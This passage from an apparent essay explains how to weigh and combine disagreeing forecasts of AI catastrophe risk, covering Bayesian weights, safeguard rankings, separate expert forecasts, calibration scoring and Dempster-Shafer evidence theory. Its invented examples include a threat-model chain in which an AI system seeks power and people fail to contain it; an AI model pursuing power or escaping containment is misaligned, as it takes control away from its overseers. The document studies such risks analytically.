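Suppose one weather model forecasts a 70% chance of rain every day and another forecasts 40%. They start with equal weights, and it rains on seven of the next ten days. That sequence is about six times as probable under the first model as under the second, so those ten days raise the first model's weight from 50% to 86%.

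A concerned model might assign AI catastrophe a 20% risk over 75 years, and a skeptical one 0.12%. If each risk is spread evenly over the period and the models start with equal weight, ten years without a catastrophe lowers the concerned model's weight from 50% to 49.3%. Only a catastrophe would change the weights quickly, so for practical purposes they stay where the modeler set them.

Modelers could instead score the models on smaller events, such as cyberattacks that use AI. Jackson and colleagues see some value in this but warn that damage estimates vary widely between sources and that incident records often don't show what the AI system contributed. A good score would also be evidence mainly about the early steps in a model's chain of events. A model could predict attacks well and still be wrong about whether people can contain an AI system that is trying to take over.

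### Comparing how models rank safeguards

The other use of several models, comparing safeguards, doesn't require observed outcomes. Models that disagree about the size of the risk may still rank safeguards in the same order, as with the two in the first three-step example.

Here is an invented example with a shortened version of Carlsmith's chain. Both camps give an 80% chance that someone builds a dangerously capable system. The concerned camp puts the chance that it seeks power at 50% and the chance that people then fail to stop it at 50%, for a total of 20%. The skeptical camp puts both at 5%, for a total of 0.2%. Three safeguards cost the same amount:

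- Containment halves the chance that people fail to stop the system.
- Alignment research reduces the chance that it seeks power by 30%.
- Slower development reduces the chance that anyone builds it by 25%.

| | Concerned branch | Skeptical branch |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 20% | 0.2% |
| Containment | 10% | 0.10% |
| Alignment research | 14% | 0.14% |
| Slower development | 15% | 0.15% |

The branches' risk estimates differ a hundredfold, but they rank the safeguards identically because the modelers assumed that both camps agree on how effective each safeguard is. Each safeguard reduces the probability of one step by the same proportion in both branches, so it reduces the total risk by that proportion whatever the other numbers are. If the modelers took those effects from a single source, the matching rankings provide no additional evidence.

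The camps may well disagree about the effects. Someone who expects AI systems to become far more capable than people will probably doubt that containment can hold them. Suppose that, with everything else unchanged, the concerned camp thinks containment reduces the chance of failure by only 10%, while the skeptical camp thinks the reduction is 80%.

| | Concerned branch | Skeptical branch |
|---|---|---|
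| No safeguard | 20% | 0.2% |
| Containment | 18% | 0.04% |
| Alignment research | 14% | 0.14% |
| Slower development | 15% | 0.15% |

Containment is now the best choice for the skeptics and the worst for the concerned camp. Averaging the branches with equal weights puts alignment research first, at 7.1% risk, and containment last, at 9.0%. This matches the concerned camp's ranking because almost all of the risk is in their branch. Containment overtakes alignment research only if the concerned camp's weight falls below about 2.4%.

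If the weights are real probabilities, the averaged ranking is the right one for reducing the risk, because it directs effort to the world with most of the danger. The skeptics could accept this and still want to know that, on their own assumptions, the money would go to a much weaker safeguard. They can see this only if the modeler publishes both branches.

A safeguard can also create risk. Bates mentions that a slowdown might leave the world without an AI system that could have helped cure a deadly pandemic. If slower development adds half a percentage point of risk in this way, it still reduces the concerned camp's total in the example from 20% to 15.5%. But it raises the skeptical camp's total from 0.2% to 0.65%, so doing nothing would be safer by that camp's estimate. A comparison of rankings should therefore always include the option of doing nothing.

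The builders of the interactive model had previously seen a dispute end in agreement on a plan. Environmental groups, oil companies, fishermen and government agencies had argued for decades over what to do with the old oil platforms off Santa Barbara, California. By the builders' account, a model focused the discussion on specific assumptions, objectives and options, and 20 of 22 organizations then supported the same plan, which the state legislature put into law. That dispute involved a known set of platforms and a limited number of options. For AI, the camps would first have to agree on which safeguards to compare, and Jackson and colleagues warn that comparing models with different structures is itself difficult. A safeguard that blocks one of Carlsmith's steps may have no counterpart in a model without that step.

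## Forecasts published separately for each group

Some forecasters publish each person's or group's results side by side instead of combining them. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, does this for its own members, and the Forecasting Research Institute does it for the groups in its surveys. Most of these forecasts are about what AI will be able to do and when. A risk model can use them in its capability step, but they don't estimate the risk itself.

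### Two forecasters with one model

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland use the same model of AI progress, but each sets his own inputs. Both forecast the arrival of an automated coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

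The model relied on METR's measurements of time horizon, the length, in human working time, of the software tasks an AI system can complete at a given success rate. It extended the trend until the horizon reached the level each forecaster thought an automated coder would need. When a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog asked why the two forecasts differed, Lifland put his own inputs into Kokotajlo's version of the model one at a time.

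| Inputs | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | June 2028 |
| The same, but the horizon doubles every 4.5 months instead of every 4 | October 2028 |
| The same, and the required horizon is 125 years instead of 1 | December 2029 |
| Lifland's medians | November 2029 |

Two inputs account for nearly all of the gap between the model's results, and most of it comes from the required horizon. Raising that horizon from 1 year to 125 years requires about seven more doublings, which would take 31 months at Lifland's rate. The delay is only 14 months because the model has the trend speeding up.

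Lifland thought he and Kokotajlo disagreed about the horizon mostly because Kokotajlo expects an automated coder to need less reliability and to face shorter tasks. Kokotajlo also had an argument that Lifland didn't feel he fully understood. Part of the gap comes from outside the model, since Lifland's overall median is roughly half a year later than his inputs imply. He called the biggest remaining difference "pure vibes-level".

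Lifland and Kokotajlo also disagree about how quickly AI systems will improve at research taste, the ability to judge which research is worth doing. Replacing Kokotajlo's value with Lifland's increases the time between an automated coder and superintelligence from 1 year to 1.75 years. This interval may matter more for a risk model than the date, because it is the time people have to notice a problem and respond.

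The AI Futures Project updated the model in August 2026, adding a third forecaster, Brendan Halstead, and two more ways to estimate what an automated coder requires. One is based on the leading AI company's revenue. The forecasters prefer the other, which is based on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. In its simplest form, this method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median inputs are an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 for an automated coder, and a doubling time of five months. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months.

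If an automated coder required an uplift of 32 instead of 20, it would arrive only three and a half months later. The new method therefore leaves much less room for disagreement at this step, where the forecasters' required horizons had differed by a factor of 125. The doubling time matters more, since a doubling time of seven months instead of five would delay the coder's arrival by eight and a half months.

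Each forecaster puts weights on the three methods, and the model mixes the results. Because forecasters are weighting their own estimates, the weights can be real degrees of belief, and Keith's objection to counting experts doesn't apply. The project doesn't mix results across forecasters. All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for somewhat more confidence. But the same people chose the inputs to all three, and they acknowledge they may have leaned subconsciously toward their existing views.

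In August, the forecasts moved slightly earlier overall. They now assume that AI development goes as fast as technically feasible and that, for example, no government slows it down. A risk modeler would have to add the chance of a slowdown separately.

### Experts, superforecasters and the public

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which reports separate medians for AI experts, superforecasters and the general public. The table combines results from the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) and a later round on risk, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

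| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| When AI completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Chance by 2050 of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 62% | 70% | 35% |

The median expert and the median superforecaster each gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median forecast for the year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

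In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters were more skeptical than experts about extinction. In 2026, they expected faster progress than the experts did and a higher chance of a major harmful event. A modeler who assumed that superforecasters are always the more skeptical group would get the direction of the 2026 disagreement wrong.

A group's median can also hide camps within the group. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the total variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. The expert median therefore also pools differing views, and separate forecasts help a risk modeler only if the groups are divided by the disagreement that matters.

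Separate forecasts from one small team can make experts seem to disagree less than they do. After the April update, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was around mid-2029 and Lifland's was around mid-2033. A reader who saw only these two might think the serious debate covered about four years, but the panel's experts put the date at 2050. The two groups' definitions differ, but both are demanding.

The round on risk also shows how a risk model can use capability forecasts. The institute asked about a catastrophe in which AI causes more than 10% of the world's population to die within five years. The median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and at 10% if it is rapid. If we treat these as the only two possibilities, someone who gives rapid progress a 20% chance gets an overall risk of 3.6%, and someone who gives it 60% gets 6.8%. Even if one person were certain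 of slow progress and another of rapid progress, their risk estimates would differ only fivefold. So among people who accept the median expert's figures, disagreement about progress up to 2030 can't explain a gap as large as the one between 20% and 0.12%.

### What readers do with two numbers

When a named person publishes a forecast with its inputs, readers can check whether it is internally consistent. One reader of the AI Futures Project's August update noticed that Kokotajlo's median date for a superhuman AI researcher was a month later than his date for AI that matches top experts at virtually everything, though the AI researcher should come first.

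Separate forecasts also show who changed their mind. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists both forecasters' medians for AGI over the years. In 2021, Kokotajlo's was 2029 and Lifland's was 2060. By January 2026, they were December 2030 and January 2035. The gap shrank from 31 years to about four, almost entirely because Lifland's median moved earlier. The average of the two would have moved from about 2044 to 2033, and a reader who saw only the average might have thought both forecasters had come to expect AGI sooner.

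According to the same post, the *Guardian*, the *Independent*, the *Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror* presented the default forecast on the model's website as Kokotajlo's view, although it used Lifland's inputs and a note on the site said so. Some of the papers also compared the team's earlier most likely year with a newer median, although the two can be far apart in a skewed forecast. The project has since made Kokotajlo's inputs the default. That probably reduces the confusion, but whichever forecast appears first will still get more attention than the others, which gives it an unstated weight.

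Readers of the August update disagreed about the separate forecasts. One thought it odd that the forecasters hadn't persuaded each other, and said he wouldn't change his view much unless they converged. Another replied that it was interesting that three people with similar information expected quite different speeds. A commenter on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* first placed their own view between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then checked their own numbers more closely and found them close to Lifland's. These are only a few comments, but the last one shows a good use of separate forecasts, which is to give readers reference points for working out their own views.

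Not everyone can do that. A Vox columnist heard two well-informed people reach contradictory conclusions about AI progress and asked how someone who knew less was supposed to tell who was right. Such a reader may take the midpoint between mid-2028 and mid-2030, which gives the two forecasters equal weight without saying so. Other readers can pick the number that suits them. A campaigner for urgent regulation could quote the superforecasters' 2028 and an opponent could quote the public's 2037, both from the same survey question. Publishing a combined figure with stated weights next to the separate ones wouldn't prevent this, but readers could compare the quoted number with it.

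### Weights from a track record

Roger Cooke, whose demand that expert judgments be testable Klügel used against the Swiss earthquake study, developed a well-known method for basing weights on past accuracy. It works as follows:

1. The analyst asks the experts some seed questions, which come from the same field as the real ones but have answers that the analyst knows or will soon learn.
2. For each question, every expert gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. If the expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true answers will fall below the range, 45% in its lower part, 45% in its upper part and 5% above it.
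3. The analyst calculates a calibration score, which is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would miss these shares by at least as much through chance alone.
4. The analyst also calculates an information score, which is higher when the ranges are narrower.
5. Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores. An expert whose calibration score is below a cutoff gets no weight.

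For the calibration score, let N be the number of questions, s the share of answers that fell in each interval, and p the expected share. The analyst compares the following quantity with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom:

2N × sum over the four intervals of s × ln(s / p)

Here are three invented experts who answer twenty seed questions, with invented information scores.

| Answers below, in the lower part, in the upper part, above | Calibration score | Information score | Weight before any cutoff |
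|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1 | 1 | 71% |
| 2, 8, 7, 3 | 0.27 | 1.5 | 28% |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.0001 | 3 | 0.03% |

The last expert gives the narrowest ranges, but half of the correct answers fall outside ranges that should contain 90% of them. Equal weighting would give this expert a third of the total weight. Cooke's method gives them almost none, without anyone having to judge whether their view of the real question is reasonable.

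The method assumes that people who do well on the seed questions will also do well on the real ones. For AI catastrophe, the closest thing to seed questions is the 2022 tournament, where superforecasters and domain experts did about equally well on the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart. Weights based on overall accuracy would therefore be close to equal.

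On AI progress alone, the experts did clearly better. The table shows the probability that each group had given to what then happened.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
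| **Average** | **24.6%** | **9.7%** |

How much this should shift the weights depends on whether the four outcomes are independent. If they were, Bayes' rule would multiply the four ratios, making the results 65 times more probable under the experts' forecasts than under the other group's. Equal starting weights would become 98% for the experts and 2% for the other group. But AI improving faster than people expected probably caused all four outcomes. If a modeler treats them as a single event and uses the averages, the weights become 72% and 28%.

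The experts' advantage on AI may also reflect a general tendency among specialists to expect fast progress in their own fields, which would make them look accurate whenever a field does move fast. Both groups expected too much progress on hydrogen made with renewable electricity and on capturing carbon dioxide from the air, and the domain experts were further off than the superforecasters.

Two other results complicate the use of individual track records. Individual forecasters didn't beat simple rules that assumed no change or continued the current trend. Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. This supports pooling for short-term questions, where many individual errors cancel, but errors are less likely to cancel between two camps with opposite assumptions about the future.

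### Updating the camps' weights

A modeler can adjust the weights before a long record accumulates. Suppose the concerned and skeptical camps start with equal weight, and the concerned camp gives some event a 60% chance while the skeptics give it 10%. The table shows their weights after updating by Bayes' rule, as in the weather example.

| | Weight on concerned camp | Weight on skeptical camp | Pooled risk from 20% and 0.12% |
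|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50% | 50% | 10.1% |
| The event happens | 86% | 14% | 17.2% |
| The event doesn't happen | 31% | 69% | 6.2% |

Before the outcome is known, the evenly weighted model gives the event a 35% chance, so the average pooled risk after the outcome is still 10.1% (35% of 17.2% plus 65% of 6.2%). A modeler who expects the evidence to raise the pooled risk on average should therefore have started with a higher figure.

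The example assumes that the event changes only the weights. Blake and Yael's 2023 forecasts on the METR question allow a more realistic calculation, because both forecasters also estimated the risk given each answer. With equal starting weights, their pooled risk is 11.6%. If METR or a similar group finds the dangerous abilities, Yael's weight rises to 68% and the pooled risk to 20.7%. If not, her weight falls to 45% and the pooled risk to 8.8%. One test can thus change a weighted average substantially while hardly changing what the skeptic believes.

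It probably should not move that far, because an event can confirm one part of a camp's view without being evidence about the rest. Suppose the model also includes people who expect fast AI progress but little danger. They give the event a 60% chance, like the concerned camp, and put the risk at 0.12%, like the skeptics. If the three views are weighted equally, the pooled risk starts at 6.7%.

| | Fast and dangerous | Fast and safe | Slow and safe | Pooled risk |
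|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 33% | 33% | 33% | 6.7% |
| The event happens | 46% | 46% | 8% | 9.3% |
| The event doesn't happen | 24% | 24% | 53% | 4.8% |

The pooled risk now rises by less than 40% when the event happens, compared with about 70% in the model with two camps. The two views that expect fast progress keep equal weight however many such events occur, because they make the same predictions. Some people do hold views like the added one, since most of the 2023 skeptics also expected AI to outperform humans at nearly all cognitive work by 2100.

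The tournament's results also suggest caution about using short-term accuracy to judge long-term forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-term accuracy and their views on long-term risks, and none was statistically significant. Short-term questions also rarely test very small probabilities. If a forecaster gives each of a hundred independent events a 0.1% chance when the true chance is 1%, there is a 37% chance that none of them happens and the mistake goes unnoticed.

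More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The domain experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. If he has, equal weights on the two groups would become 90% for the domain experts and 10% for the superforecasters. If he hasn't, which both groups thought far more likely, the weights would barely move, to 48% and 52%.

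## Belief and plausibility instead of one probability

Most AI forecasts so far are single probabilities. Someone who says 20% may have a lot of evidence on both sides or almost none, and the number doesn't show which. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) proposes describing an AI risk with three numbers instead: the strength of the evidence for a catastrophe, the strength of the evidence against it, and the remaining ignorance.

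### A die with three hidden faces

Lohn explains the idea with a six-sided die. Someone has seen three of its faces, one with a star and two blank, and doesn't know what is on the other three. The Belief in a star is the strength of the evidence for it, which is 1/6 because only one face certainly has a star. The Plausibility is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against a star. Two faces are certainly blank, so it is 4/6. Both terms come from Dempster–Shafer theory, a mathematical theory of evidence that Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s.

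If C is the evidence for an outcome, N the evidence against it and I the ignorance, the three add up to one, and:

Belief = C

Plausibility = C + I = 1 − N

Lohn writes the three numbers as a triplet, [C, N, I], which is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] for the die. He calculates a probability from it as C / (C + N), which gives 1/3. This assumes stars are as common on the hidden faces as on the visible ones. Someone who gave each hidden face an even chance of a star would get 5/12, and nothing about the die shows which answer is better.

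According to the brief, probability suits randomness, while ignorance calls for other tools. Many people would dispute that. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* points out that every published probability of AI doom is already subjective, meaning it measures how strongly a person believes something given the evidence. People can state a subjective probability for the hidden faces too. The better argument for the triplet is that this probability wouldn't show how many faces they had seen.

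### The same Belief behind a 250-fold gap

At the start of the 2023 exchange, the median probability of catastrophe was 25% in the concerned camp and 0.1% in the skeptical camp. Lohn shows that two camps with these probabilities could have the same Belief in catastrophe. The added last column splits the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes.

| | Evidence for (Belief) | Evidence against | Ignorance | Plausibility | C / (C + N) | Ignorance split evenly |
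|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 99.85% | 25% | 50% |
| Skeptical | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 50.05% | 0.1% | 25% |

Camps like these would agree on the strength of the case for expecting catastrophe but disagree on the strength of the case against it and on how much is unknown. More debate about the arguments for expecting catastrophe would then do little to reduce their disagreement, so a modeler could concentrate on the reasons for expecting safety.

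Nobody asked the forecasters for these numbers, and Lohn thinks the real camps probably differ in Belief as well. The concerned camp cites the precedent of mammals dying out after humans arrived, which counts as evidence for catastrophe, while the skeptics assume change will be slow, which counts as evidence against it.

The example also depends on the formula for turning a triplet into a probability. C / (C + N) ignores the size of the ignorance, so a tiny amount of evidence can produce any probability. If the concerned camp's evidence for catastrophe rose from 0.05% to 0.15%, its probability would double to 50%, with more than 99% still unknown. Splitting the ignorance evenly instead shrinks the 250-fold gap to a twofold one.

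Ignorance is also hard to measure. A die has six faces, so anyone can count the hidden ones. For AI, Lohn suggests asking experts what fraction of the necessary information they know. But nobody knows how much information would be necessary, so two experts with identical knowledge could answer 1% and 50%.

### Dempster's and Yager's rules

Lohn uses two rules to combine the views of several experts, and illustrates them with a courtroom example. One witness, who is 80% reliable, accuses Colonel Mustard of a murder. Another, who is 75% reliable, accuses Professor Plum. A reliable witness is right, and an unreliable one provides no information.

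| Case | Chance before comparing the testimony | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Both are reliable | 60% | Impossible, since there was one killer |
| Only the first is reliable | 20% | Mustard did it |
| Only the second is reliable | 15% | Plum did it |
| Neither is reliable | 5% | Nothing |

Dempster's rule discards the impossible case and scales up the others until they add up to 100%. The Belief that Mustard did it is then 20/40, or 50%, and ignorance is 12.5%. Yager's rule leaves the other cases unchanged and counts the impossible case as ignorance. The Belief that Mustard did it stays at 20%, and ignorance rises to 65%.

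A full probability model would also need the probability that an unreliable witness accuses Mustard. Leaving that out is a basic feature of the theory. In *Belief in Belief Functions*, Laskey (2013) describes the difference from a Bayesian model as the analyst not updating on the parts of the evidence that have no stated probabilities.

For two experts on AI risk, the calculation has five steps:

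1. Add up the products that support catastrophe: C₁C₂ + C₁I₂ + I₁C₂.
2. Do the same for no catastrophe: N₁N₂ + N₁I₂ + I₁N₂.
3. Multiply the two experts' ignorance: I₁I₂.
4. Calculate the conflict, where one expert's evidence contradicts the other's: K = C₁N₂ + N₁C₂.
5. For Dempster's rule, divide the first three results by 1 − K. For Yager's rule, add K to the ignorance.

The camps' final medians were 20% and 0.12%, and the modeler first has to turn each into a triplet. Lohn describes two extreme ways to do this. The modeler can treat the remaining probability as evidence against catastrophe, so that 20% becomes [0.2, 0.8, 0], or as ignorance, so that it becomes [0.2, 0, 0.8].

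With no ignorance, the products are:

- Both for catastrophe: 0.2 × 0.0012 = 0.00024
- Both against: 0.8 × 0.9988 = 0.79904
- Conflict: 0.2 × 0.9988 + 0.8 × 0.0012 = 0.20072

Dempster's rule divides 0.00024 by 0.79928, which gives 0.03%. Yager's rule leaves the Belief at 0.024% and adds the conflict to it, which gives a Plausibility of 20.1%. The table includes a compromise from the brief, in which the modeler treats each expert as 30% reliable and counts the other 70% as ignorance.

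| What the rest of each forecast means | Dempster: Belief and Plausibility | Yager: Belief and Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence against catastrophe | 0.03% and 0.03% | 0.024% and 20.1% |
| Ignorance | 20.1% and 100% | 20.1% and 100% |
| Evidence against, with 30% reliability | 4.3% and 54% | 4.2% and 55% |

### Why the answers differ so much

The 0.03% is lower than either camp's forecast because both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence. With no ignorance, Dempster's rule multiplies the camps' odds, 0.25 × 0.0012. That is correct for two people who started at 50% and then found separate evidence against catastrophe. If both had started at 1% instead, the concerned camp's 20% would reflect strong evidence for catastrophe, and combining the two camps' evidence would give 2.9%.

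When the rest of each forecast counts as ignorance, the calculation contains no evidence against catastrophe. The skeptics' 0.12% then adds slightly to the evidence for it, so including their forecast raises the Belief from 20% to 20.1%.

Larger groups make this worse. Suppose eleven people each assign 20% to catastrophe. Dempster's rule gives a Belief of about 1 in 4 million if the remaining 80% is treated as evidence against catastrophe, and 91% if it is treated as ignorance.

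When there are more than two experts, the result of Yager's rule also depends on the order in which they are combined. For example, with one concerned forecaster and two skeptics, none of whom assigns any mass to ignorance, the Plausibility of catastrophe is 20% if the concerned forecaster comes last and 0.14% if a skeptic does. A modeler can avoid this by combining all three at once, which gives 20.2%.

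By the end, the 2023 camps had mostly seen the same evidence, so neither rule suits them. Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling of the triplets for experts who interpret the same evidence differently. This gives a Belief of 1.7% under both extreme conversions, but Plausibility is still 1.7% under one and 100% under the other.

Lohn calls it an important shortcoming that the available techniques can produce "strange and varied outcomes". The best-known example comes from Lotfi Zadeh. One doctor is 99% sure that a patient has a brain tumor, another is 99% sure of a concussion, and each gives meningitis 1%. Dempster's rule makes meningitis certain, because it is the only diagnosis that neither doctor excludes. *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory*, a 2002 survey from Sandia National Laboratories, reviews some of the many other rules, but a modeler still has to decide which one fits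 the AI camps.

Lohn also concedes in the brief that Belief and Plausibility, like probability, are attempts to "quantify the unknowable". The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that estimates of extinction risk from AI lack the justification that policymaking requires, and the same objection applies to a triplet of guesses. Lohn answers that accuracy isn't his main aim. He wants policymakers to keep asking for a probability, but also to ask how strong the evidence for the catastrophe is and how strong the evidence against it is. Those questions could be useful even to a modeler who never combines the answers.

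### Pearl's objections and the replies

Lohn quotes the computer scientist Judea Pearl, a frequent critic of the theory, as agreeing that it offers a rich language for describing evidence. But Lohn doesn't quote what Pearl (1990) says next in *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, which is that the available methods for combining evidence can't use this richness and that simpler methods compete with them.

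His main objection is that Belief measures the probability that the evidence proves a statement, whereas a decision usually depends on the probability that the statement is true. Suppose one of three potential killers will strike, and each has independently picked a weapon at random, with a 20% chance of a gun. Nobody knows how the killer will be chosen. Whoever the killer is, the chance of a gun seems to be 20%. But all three must have picked guns for the evidence to prove that the killer will use one, so the Belief is 0.2³, or 0.8%.

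Philippe Smets, who developed his own version of the theory, came up with this example and defended the 0.8%, arguing that the person choosing the killer might know who had which weapon and prefer knives. Pearl, in *Rejoinder to Comments on "Reasoning With Belief Functions"*, asked whether the answer would still be 0.8% if the killer were chosen before anyone picked a weapon. He saw no way to express that information in Smets's model. People who act on Belief can also waste money on useless information. For example, they might pay to learn the killer's name, because any name would raise their Belief in a gun from 0.8% to 20%.

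Pearl also denies that the gap between Belief and Plausibility measures ignorance. In a well-known puzzle, one of three prisoners will be executed, each with a probability of 1/3. The first asks a jailer to name another prisoner who is safe, and the jailer names the second. If the first prisoner is to be executed, the jailer could have named either of the others, and nobody knows how likely he was to name the second. The first prisoner's risk could therefore be anything from 0 to 1/2. Dempster's rule gives a Belief and a Plausibility of exactly 1/2, so the gap is zero even though the jailer's preference is unknown. The camps' 0.03% is falsely precise in the same way.

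Defenders of the theory answered in different ways:

- Shafer argued that Dempster's rule doesn't apply to the prisoners, because of how the jailer's answer is linked to the verdict.
- Enrique Ruspini and two colleagues also thought the rule didn't apply, because the answer isn't independent of the process that decided who was guilty. Pearl replied that evidence always has to depend on what it is evidence for, so this restriction would leave the rule with almost nothing to do.
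- Ruspini, Lowrance and Strat (1992), in *Understanding Evidential Reasoning*, defended the theory as a form of ordinary probability that uses intervals where probabilities are unknown.
- *The validity of Dempster-Shafer belief functions* (1992) objected to the burden of proof. Pearl, on this account, presumes that probability is enough unless someone shows that another method is clearly better.

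A more recent defense of the theory fits AI risk well. Fioretti (2023), in *Sherlock Holmes Doesn't Play Dice*, argues that an extended version can express the fear of events nobody has yet imagined, while probability covers only the possibilities a decision-maker has in mind. A modeler can add a branch for unknown causes to an ordinary probability model, but would have to invent a probability for it.

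Pearl's own proposal was to use Belief to describe new evidence, then turn it into a likelihood ratio and apply it to a starting probability:

likelihood ratio = Plausibility of catastrophe / Plausibility of no catastrophe

When the rest of each camp's forecast is ignorance, the Plausibility of catastrophe is 100% and that of no catastrophe is 79.9%, so the ratio is 1.25. A Belief of 20% and a Plausibility of 100% therefore raise a starting probability of 1% to only about 1.25%, and one of 50% to 56%. The result depends mostly on the starting probability, which is what the camps disagree about.

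### A range from one camp to the other

A modeler who wants to show the disagreement can also report the range from one camp's probability to the other's, here 0.12% to 20%. This requires no triplets and no assumption of independence. The range includes every result that a linear pool, which is a weighted average of the two forecasts, could give, but not the 0.03% from Dempster's rule.

Updating a range is simple when the camps agree about new evidence. If the evidence multiplies everyone's odds by ten, the range becomes 1.2% to 71%. Updating also gives a sensible range in the prisoner puzzle, from 0 to 1/2. But Pearl notes that ranges updated this way tend to be very broad and not very informative, though they help show where knowledge is missing.

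The modeler should calculate the overall risk for each complete branch and take the range from those totals, rather than combine the ranges for each step. In the earlier cyberattack example, the experts disagreed about which of two steps would stop an attack but agreed that the overall risk was 9%. Multiplying the lowest answers together (0.1 × 0.1) and then the highest (0.9 × 0.9) would wrongly give a range of 1% to 81%.

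Ranges also depend on who takes part, because adding a forecaster can widen the range but never narrow it. With individual forecasts from the 2023 exchange instead of medians, the range would run from 0.0001% to 55%.

### Choosing with only a range

Some decisions can be made from the range alone. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 1,000 units. Even at a 20% probability, the expected loss is 200, so both camps would reject a safeguard that costs 250, even if it removed all the risk. Likewise, an AI system meets a 5% risk limit if its whole range is below 5%.

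When the range doesn't show which option is best, the decision-maker needs a rule for choosing. The table compares three options for the same catastrophe, assuming that the camps agree on what each safeguard does. Each expected loss includes the cost of the safeguard. Regret is the difference between an option's expected loss and that of the best option at the same probability.

| Option | Cost | Risk removed | Expected loss at 0.12% | Expected loss at 20% | Largest regret |
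|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | None | 1 | 200 | 120 |
| Modest safeguard | 10 | Half | 11 | 110 | 30 |
| Strict safeguard | 60 | 90% | 60 | 80 | 59 |

A decision-maker who guards against the worst case looks only at the losses at 20% and picks the strict safeguard. One who minimizes the largest regret picks the modest safeguard, because it is never more than 30 units worse than the best option. The modest safeguard also has the lowest expected loss under a linear pool if the concerned camp has between about 9% and 62% of the weight.

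Guarding against the worst case here amounts to giving the concerned camp all the weight. If the skeptics are right, the strict safeguard costs 60 units to prevent an expected loss of about 1. Minimizing the maximum regret takes some account of the skeptics, but one extreme forecast can also change its result. The strict safeguard has the smallest maximum regret once the upper end of the range passes about 27%, so the most worried participant's 55% would change the choice. An extreme skeptic has almost no influence, because lowering the bottom of the range from 0.12% to 0.0001% changes the regrets by about one unit.

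Using Plausibility as the upper end would be more extreme. With an upper end of 20%, someone guarding against the worst case prefers the strict safeguard to the modest one as long as it costs less than 90. With a Plausibility of 100%, that limit rises to 410. Lohn expects that high Plausibility figures may lead to more aggressive policy. But any danger without evidence against it has a Plausibility of 100%, so Plausibility can't be used to decide which of several poorly understood dangers deserves the money.

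Guarding against the worst case doesn't always favor stricter safeguards, either. Suppose someone argues that the strict safeguard could itself cause an equally damaging catastrophe, with a probability of up to 25%. The strict safeguard's worst-case loss then rises from 80 to 330, and the modest safeguard becomes the cautious choice. The decision therefore depends on which dangers the modeler thought to include.

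A decision-maker can also compromise by giving some weight to the worst end of the range and the rest to the best end. In the original example, this is the same calculation as the linear pool. But calling the concerned camp's weight a degree of caution makes clear that it expresses an attitude to risk, so nobody has to defend it as the probability that the concerned camp is right.
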